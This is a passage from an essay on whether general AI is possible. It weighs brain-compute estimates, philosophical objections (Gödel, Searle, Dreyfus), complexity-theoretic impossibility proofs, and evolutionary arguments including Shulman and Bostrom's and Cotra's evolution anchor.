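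The Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022 for tens of thousands of dollars, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the reduced precision that AI developers use. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one H100 does as much calculation as a brain. Matching a brain would take a million chips at his pessimistic figure, and the largest AI companies already buy hundreds of thousands. Good's worry in 1965 that nobody would pay for an artificial brain looks much weaker now.

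However, a machine also needs memory. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a brain holds 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith's figures also cover only the compute needed to run the right software. Finding that software, or training a model until it has the same abilities, could take vastly more compute, and the amount cannot be inferred from the brain's speed.

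Emulation has advanced slowly, mainly because it needs measurements that nobody knows how to make at scale. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strong the connections are or how they change. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Other researchers turned the map into a simulation with very simple neurons, and it correctly predicted which cells make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. A year later, a different project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, about a millionth of the volume of a human brain. These results are good reasons to think wiring explains a lot of behaviour. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the second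 premise of Chalmers's argument remains a forecast.

### Gödel's theorem, rules and understanding

The older objections to machine intelligence don't depend on progress in brain emulation. The best known comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which applies to any consistent system of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement about numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so the statement is true.

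John Lucas argued in 1961 that a computer is such a system of rules, so it cannot prove its own Gödel statement. A person can see that the statement is true, he said, and he concluded that no computer can equal a human mind. Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the mistake in this reasoning. A person can see only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that the statement itself is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent. This is easy to believe of a few axioms for arithmetic, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a mind. People also contradict themselves, and the theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems.

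Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument and concluded that human thought relies on a physical process that no ordinary computer can imitate. He looked for this process in quantum effects inside neurons. Most physicists doubt that such effects could survive there. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states involved would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain would still be a mechanical system, and people could build artificial devices that use the same quantum processes. The emulation argument does not require the machine to be a conventional computer.

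*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies Penrose's objection as a claim about what Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. If the objection were correct, it would count strongly against existing methods, which all run on conventional chips, but it would not rule out general AI in principle.

Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) had a narrower target, the attempt by most AI researchers of the time to capture intelligence in explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work this way. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of rules about braking distances, and anyone who tried to write the list would need more rules about when to apply each rule, without end. Chalmers points out that this is compatible with the brain being a machine that works by other means,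 such as a neural network. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. The language models of 2026 learned to talk from examples rather than from written rules of conversation, so they don't have the weakness he described. His emphasis on the body's role in intelligence is harder to dismiss, at least for tasks that involve physical skill.

Searle objected in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the book to match the symbols and pass back suitable answers. To the people outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, but the person inside does not understand a word. One common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book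 and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese.

The possibility of general AI doesn't depend on who wins this exchange. Searle supposes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a definition of intelligence based on performance requires nothing more. If the room negotiates a contract, the terms bind the other party whether or not anything inside the room understands Chinese. Chalmers, who thinks an emulation would have a mind, therefore sets the issue aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. Searle also accepted that a physical thing could think. He wrote that "our bodies with our brains" are machines, in a passage quoted in Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

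People still use both old arguments. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on Searle and Gödel to argue that neural networks will not become general at any scale. It also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need, so its conclusion applies to neural networks rather than to all machines.

### The claim that minds are too complex to model

A newer objection accepts that the brain is physical but denies that anyone can model it well enough. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of a book they first published in 2022, that general AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer cannot reproduce anything that lacks an adequate model. They call a person in a natural and social environment a complex system,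 meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They believe mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

Landgrebe and Smith's technical argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, per round. After a hundred rounds, players who started with £100 have over £13,000 on average, because a few were extremely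 lucky, while the typical player has about 52p.

Training reduces a machine learning model's average error on a sample of cases, and developers use that average to predict how the model will do later. The prediction is reliable only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the sample, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the sample. A model that learned to forecast airline bookings from data up to 2019 would have failed badly in the spring of 2020. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations unlike those in any training data, and that excellent results in training therefore guarantee nothing about later performance.

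The gamble is an odd illustration because it is non-ergodic yet trivial to model. A few lines of code are enough to calculate that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically get richer by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. Their argument then depends on the absence of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Conversations and traffic are complex systems by their definition, and both are full of patterns.

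Good results in training don't guarantee success in new situations, either for a machine or for a person starting a new job. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to unfamiliar situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also describe themselves as strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system does what they consider impossible for a machine. The remaining dispute is whether engineers could ever build another such system.

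The argument from physics rests on a principle proposed by David Deutsch, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that a classical computer can't do this for quantum systems, so the computer would have to be a quantum one. If the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that the simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and that nobody could ever measure all this. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events for one brain, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

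No one will ever measure 10²⁶ particles, but this rules out only the most detailed form of emulation, the one in the last row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The objection about a single course of events would also apply to people, because a human life is a single course of events. A machine that responded to the world as one competent person might would have general intelligence, even if it couldn't forecast next year's election.

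Rapaport makes a similar criticism of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He argues that a perfect model of a brain is unnecessary, because a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, and people themselves get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world. He also distinguishes what is logically impossible from what cannot be done with known methods. Turing's proof about which programs eventually stop establishes a logical impossibility, but Landgrebe and Smith show only that known mathematical methods are inadequate. To rule out new methods, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but Rapaport observes that people before Newton could have made the same mistake about physics.

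Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against the argument from benchmarks, the claim that rising test scores show general ability. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software, was a standard measure of progress until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory. On a harder successor built to avoid such leaks, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the original. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of this gap is due to the successor's greater difficulty, and that flawed tests do not show that general AI is impossible.

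Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with new material, kept out of the training data and continually refreshed, will show that machines can't cope with anything they haven't seen. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be unfamiliar, and GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them with OpenAI's adapter a month before the prediction appeared. This is evidence against the prediction, although the games are far simpler than the open environments Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

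### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Other critics have tried to supply the proof that Rapaport demands. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so that some program could imitate it. They then try to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They therefore allow that general AI is possible in principle but deny that engineers can reach it by learning from data.

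They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has access to a distribution D of human behaviour, from which she can draw as many examples as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and contains no errors. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that acts like a human often enough to meet this condition:

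$$p \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

The program faces situations drawn from D, each of which takes up to n bits to describe, and p is the probability that it does something a person might do. Of the m possible behaviours, h are human-like in a given situation, so a random choice would be human-like with probability h/m. The program has to beat that probability by a margin of ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

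This is a very low bar. Suppose that n is 100 and that people might respond in 4 of 16 possible ways. A random choice is human-like 25% of the time. If the margin is 1/n², the program's choices have to be human-like 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success is similarly non-negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the task is intractable. In the hardest cases, the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. The function 2ⁿ, for example, grows this way. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is far too many steps for any computer. Like most results of this kind, theirs assumes that certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, which nobody has proved.

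The proof uses a comparison with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. This can be hard because labels can look random to anyone who lacks the key to the code that produced them. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

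Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that does noticeably better than chance. If none exists, no program it finds can do noticeably better than chance. She could therefore use the best score to determine quickly whether a perfect program exists. Hirahara's result rules this out, so she cannot have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

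Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in an astronomical number of situations. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling one mental ability at a time, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step where Dr. Ingenia switches problems. Her method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof it has to learn from the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. The only condition on their distribution is that a computer can generate examples from it efficiently. A method that is excellent at learning how people behave could fail on these examples, so its failure would not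 show that it cannot learn human behaviour. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern of this very broad kind, but computer scientists already knew something similar.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet" throughout the proof changes none of the mathematics, and the conclusion becomes that no fast method can learn to recognise the pictures, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would prove that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

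The mistake resembles the one in the no-free-lunch objection, except that this proof concerns the worst possible world rather than an average over all worlds. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey grammar. Learning methods can have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, and a bias that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an older example of the difference between worst cases and practice. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network with just two hidden units and one output unit is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

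A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains some of the hard patterns, such as encrypted messages, which nobody could learn to predict without the key. But a general AI doesn't need to be able to guess someone's secret key, since other people can't either. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no inductive bias makes it learnable. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

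Even a repaired proof might not rule out general AI, because a machine can perform at human level without acting like a human. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, Astra needed about half as many actions as the typical successful human player. A program that closely imitated people would have needed more actions than Astra did.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds a more general difficulty for anyone who believes both that the mind is physical and that producing human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth did produce it, so either the supposedly hard problems are easy after all, or something astronomically unlikely happened here. This counts against the idea that no feasible process could lead to a mind. It doesn't directly refute the narrower claim of van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution did not work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

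### What the brain leaves open

The brain is strong evidence that a machine could in principle have general intelligence. The two newest objections do little to weaken this evidence, since Landgrebe and Smith consider the mind physical and van Rooij and colleagues allow that a program for it could exist. The brain is weaker evidence that engineers can build such a machine. Emulating a brain would let them do so without a theory of intelligence, as Good suggested in 1959, but it would require far better measurements of living brains than anyone can make today.

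The brain provides very little evidence for favouring one method of building general AI over another. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand as possible routes, and doubts only the last. In 2010 he thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, that nobody had come close, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. He noted that emulation might lead no further than human level, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent.

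Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from the brain, but the two learn very differently. A child becomes fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train large language models on trillions. An adult brain also runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. A far more efficient way of learning than the current one must therefore exist. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a new method, but it is not evidence that existing methods are enough.

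## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of building general intelligence

Natural selection produced the human brain without a designer, over hundreds of millions of years, by preserving random changes that helped animals reproduce. Step 3 of the argument is that engineers, who can plan ahead, should therefore be able to find a design that works.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and people far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. Intelligence had also evolved more than once, so Moravec was confident that people could achieve it "in short order". A later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), states explicitly that if something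 evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

This is false as a claim about present technology, since nobody can build a mosquito that feeds itself and lays eggs. Aeroplanes succeeded because their designers ignored most of what a bird does and concentrated on lift and power. The analogy is therefore encouraging only if engineers can also separate intelligence from everything else a brain does for an animal.

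In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, doubted that the ideas of the time would necessarily produce human-level intelligence, even on computers a billion times more powerful. He also observed that some possible designs could never evolve. Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for people. The evolutionary argument for general AI depends on the reverse claim, that engineers can produce whatever evolution can. Shulman believes this because intelligent search should be much faster than blind search, so evolution sets an upper limit on the difficulty of building general intelligence.

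Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do it, people can do it before long. He accepts that someone could resist the argument by saying that evolution needed supernatural help, an impossibly complex history or an enormous amount of luck. To meet this objection, he specifies in both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who suspects that evolution needed a great deal of luck can now deny the first.

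### Two versions of the argument

The most careful study of how much luck evolution might have needed is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They distinguish two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers choose:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
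3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers repeat the evolutionary process on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of programs, tests the results and copies the most successful. This version of the argument keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to match all the selection in humanity's evolutionary past within a reasonable time.

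Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and grant premise 4, so the argument from problem difficulty depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 assumes that engineers are good at solving problems of this kind, and the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone who is optimistic enough about AI researchers doesn't need the argument, because they would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument is most useful to people who have moderate confidence in engineers and want to know whether the problem is manageable.

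### The cost of repeating evolution

For the second version, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. They started with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

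The simulation must cover a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than real time. The FLOPS needed are therefore 10²⁵ (the number of neurons) × 10⁹ (the speedup) × the FLOPS needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The last column below shows how long computers would take to become fast enough if they started at 10¹⁶ FLOPS and improved tenfold every 6.7 years. The starting figure is the speed of the best supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, and the rate of improvement is what they took to be the recent rate for ordinary computers.

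| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | Total FLOPS | Years of progress needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 121 to 127 |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 141 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 161 |
| Separate parts of each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 181 to 188 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a mistake. Their least demanding model needs 1 FLOPS per neuron, a thousandth of what the 1,000-FLOPS model needs, which gives 10³⁴. They would get 10³¹ only by applying that thousandfold reduction twice.

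The difference matters for their next claim, that even a century of Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) would not close the gap. At their rate, a century would bring about fifteen tenfold improvements, taking a computer from 10¹⁶ to 10³¹ FLOPS. That would be just enough for the cheapest simulation under the printed figure, but it is a thousand times too little under the corrected one, so their conclusion is right. They add that more hardware or a longer run could supply only a few more powers of ten. That might be enough for the cheapest simulation, but it would still be far too little for the more detailed ones.

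However, an engineer would not have to repeat all of evolution's work. Much of evolution went into the chemistry of cells, including how they get energy, and computers already have a power supply. Even among animals with brains, natural selection did not favour intelligence alone. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection also went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can leave a species stuck with a design that no small change would improve. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using progressively harder tests, and discard hopeless variants early. A test might also need far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life.

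Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Cutting the corrected low estimate by 25 powers of ten leaves 10⁹ FLOPS, less than a cheap phone provides, while cutting the high estimate by 5 leaves 10³⁹. This range is too wide to support a forecast, and they doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. The remaining argument, from problem difficulty, does not depend on a compute estimate but still depends on premise 2.

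### What people can infer from having evolved

The evolution of human intelligence on Earth supports Premise 2 less than it seems to, because Earth is not a randomly chosen planet. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth series of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and intelligent beings evolve by luck on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, everyone who can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes produce observers.

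The evolution of sonar in bats provides evidence without this bias. Suppose that sonar evolves either on every planet with intelligent life or on only 1% of them, and that the two hypotheses are initially equally likely. Intelligent beings could exist on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth makes the first hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the second. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't support a similar inference, because intelligent beings would find it on their own planet however rarely it evolves. *Observer selection effects*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, lists other coincidences that every intelligent species might find in its past, such as a stabilising moon and a giant planet that deflects comets.

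How much this weakens premise 2 depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One person, who knows all this but can't see the others, learns that her room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

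Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers in some group, here everyone God created. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, her chance of being in one of them was only 1 in 100. Her room number is therefore a hundred times as likely under heads as under tails, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

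Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so she starts out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely. Her low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends up thinking the two are equally likely.

| | Chance of heads before she sees the number | Chance of heads afterwards |
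| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The same reasoning applies to civilisations on planets as to people in rooms. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group, the fact that humans evolved does not help decide between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because every member of the group would observe the same thing in either case. Under SIA, it is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which predicts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers. Biological evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But SIA does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because if intelligence appeared quickly and everywhere, few civilisations would find, as humans do, that theirs took 4.5 billion years to arise and that no aliens had reached their planet first.

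SIA therefore gives premise 2 all the support it needs, almost regardless of the evolutionary record. One strange consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does. People who accept SIA can take premise 2 as established, but anyone else needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

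### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should expect to find that every step needed for human intelligence happened among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was. They have no such reason to expect similar abilities in other animal lineages, so finding them there suggests that these abilities are not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl for a long time, retreating to its den between attempts, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. The human and crow lineages separated about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire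 into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. According to Moravec, Indian elephants that wore bells stuffed them with mud so they could steal bananas at night.

Some of this is anecdote, but more recent research supports the general picture. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* also counts honeybees, dragonflies and some spiders among animals with complex cognition. An article quoted by the economist Brad DeLong reports that birds and mammals have very similar circuits for complex thought, although they form in different brain regions and in a different order. According to the same article, a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

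So the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain probably did not need extraordinary luck, but there may have been luck before it began. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, whose nervous system may have had some rare property that made it easy to extend. Eyes similarly evolved many times, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. Some of these animals may also have shared luck later. Some older fossil measurements suggest that brains stopped growing relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs and started again only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same accident as humans, although this would be harder to believe of octopuses.

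Evolution may also have needed luck to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence, since no other lineage has reached human level. A crow's brain might be like a chess program, which is excellent within its range but cannot be developed into anything more general. However, the first species to develop technology tends to prevent a second from doing so. Humans have driven many animals extinct and occupied the niche that a rival would need, so the absence of a rival is only weak evidence that this step was hard.

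The timing of human evolution can narrow down how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use a model developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which a hard step is one that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and humans appeared about 80% of the way through, with about 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves at least this early is therefore 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, about 1% with twenty and one in five billion with a hundred.

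Evolution therefore probably involved no more than about seven hard steps. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one of them happened in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. This is good evidence against the idea that human intelligence needed hundreds of lucky accidents. But the model doesn't limit how hard each step was. A step that would normally take a trillion years would look the same in the evolutionary record as one that would normally take ten billion, because observers exist only on planets where the step happened in time.

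The late arrival of humans also suggests that intelligence does not evolve very easily, since otherwise it would probably have appeared early in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the record gives premise 2 moderate support at best. Even if the origin of life was extremely improbable, that would not make general AI any harder to build. The important steps for an engineer are likely to be those after the first nervous systems, where the evidence from other animals is strongest.

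### Whether the ancestral environment was necessary

Even if evolution needed little luck, human intelligence might have depended on some feature of the environment it evolved in. One suggestion is a social arms race, in which people who became better at outwitting or cooperating with one another put pressure on everyone else to improve. This may have given humans enough social intelligence to transmit culture on a large scale, and without culture each generation would have to start again.

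Ngo replies that developers could recreate most such features, including this one, in artificial training environments and neural networks. AlphaZero's games against itself were a simple arms race, since its opponent improved whenever it did. A social version would need many agents and a much richer world, but it seems feasible. This reply assumes that developers would know which features to include, or could find out by trial and error. If intelligence depended on an unnoticed combination of climate, diet and the shape of the hand, they might search for a long time.

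Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that mimics nature most closely, though a sceptic might insist on a physically realistic copy of the ancestral world. Simulating that world down to the last particle would take an infeasible amount of computation. Using robots in the real world would not solve the problem, because the important stages could take millions of years at the speed of real life. Shulman and Bostrom would expect better results from an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight.

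### Cotra's evolution anchor and the largest training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed to train it in several ways, each based on a quantity from biology. For one estimate, the evolution anchor, she assumed that training would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in humanity's evolutionary past performed. According to a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra treated the average ancestor as roughly equivalent to a nematode worm and supposed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, together performing about 10²⁵ operations per second. In a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations (FLOP).

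This agrees well with the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's inputs do not lead to that figure.

The compute needed could exceed the evolutionary anchor. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts the count of neurons but objects that a simulation of evolution would also need an environment. The selection effect could also raise the estimate. If only one planet in a million with life produces intelligence, engineers would have to simulate about a million Earths before they could expect a success, and the compute required would rise to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10%.

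Companies rarely publish the compute of their largest training runs, but outsiders can estimate it. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the compute available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the evolution anchor is about 10¹⁵ times larger.

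GPT-6 Astra was trained with far less compute than evolution used, yet it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and the best models write software and prove theorems. These abilities suggest that general intelligence doesn't require a search on the scale of evolution, and that evolution's compute is a very poor estimate of how much engineers need to produce them. Part of the reason is that training calculates, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the error, instead of relying on random mutation. It therefore gets far more information from each example than natural selection gets from the life or death of an animal. These results support premise 3 better than anything available in 2012, when Shulman and Bostrom could only guess at how much less compute engineers might need.

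However, language models learn from text written by people, whose brains are the result of the search that the anchor measures, whereas evolution started from nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to produce general intelligence without such text. This hardly matters to engineers, who can use the existing text, but it may matter for any ability that people have never put into words.

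The comparison also doesn't show that the abilities models still lack will cost as little to develop as the ones they have. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, took Cotra's projections to mean that even the evolution anchor would probably become affordable this century. But if a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, one of 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²³ dollars at the same prices, around a billion times the world's annual output. If lasting memory, for example, required a search as large as evolution's, no company could pay for it without enormous improvements in hardware and algorithms.

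## How training on some tasks can give ability at others

Step 5 of the argument is that a model can become good at tasks it wasn't trained to do. Ngo's case for this starts with a shortage of data. He expects the task-based approach, which trains a model directly on a task, to succeed wherever developers can collect or generate enough examples. But there are very few examples for some of the most valuable jobs, and his main example of such a job is being a chief executive.

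AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, and every game had a clear result. A chief executive sets a strategy, chooses whom to hire and gives speeches. The right choices depend on the industry and the company's culture, competitors and relations with governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. If 500 large companies each replace their chief executive every eight years, there are only about 6,000 careers to learn from in a century, and nobody can rerun one with a different decision. Ngo doubts that a simulation could make up for the shortage of examples, because it would have to include so much of the world.

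His solution is to train a system on other tasks, which may look very different from running a company. The argument has four steps:

1. Some valuable jobs supply too little data for direct training.
2. These jobs need skills, such as planning and learning quickly, that are also useful in tasks with plenty of data.
3. Training on the data-rich tasks can give a system these skills in a form it can reuse.
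4. Developers can therefore build a system that learns the valuable jobs with little further training.

Ngo suggests that an agent could learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and then adapt quickly to the real one. He thinks people already work this way. Human brains evolved among small groups of hunter-gatherers, yet some people become good chief executives after a few decades of experience. He says much the same of entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields.

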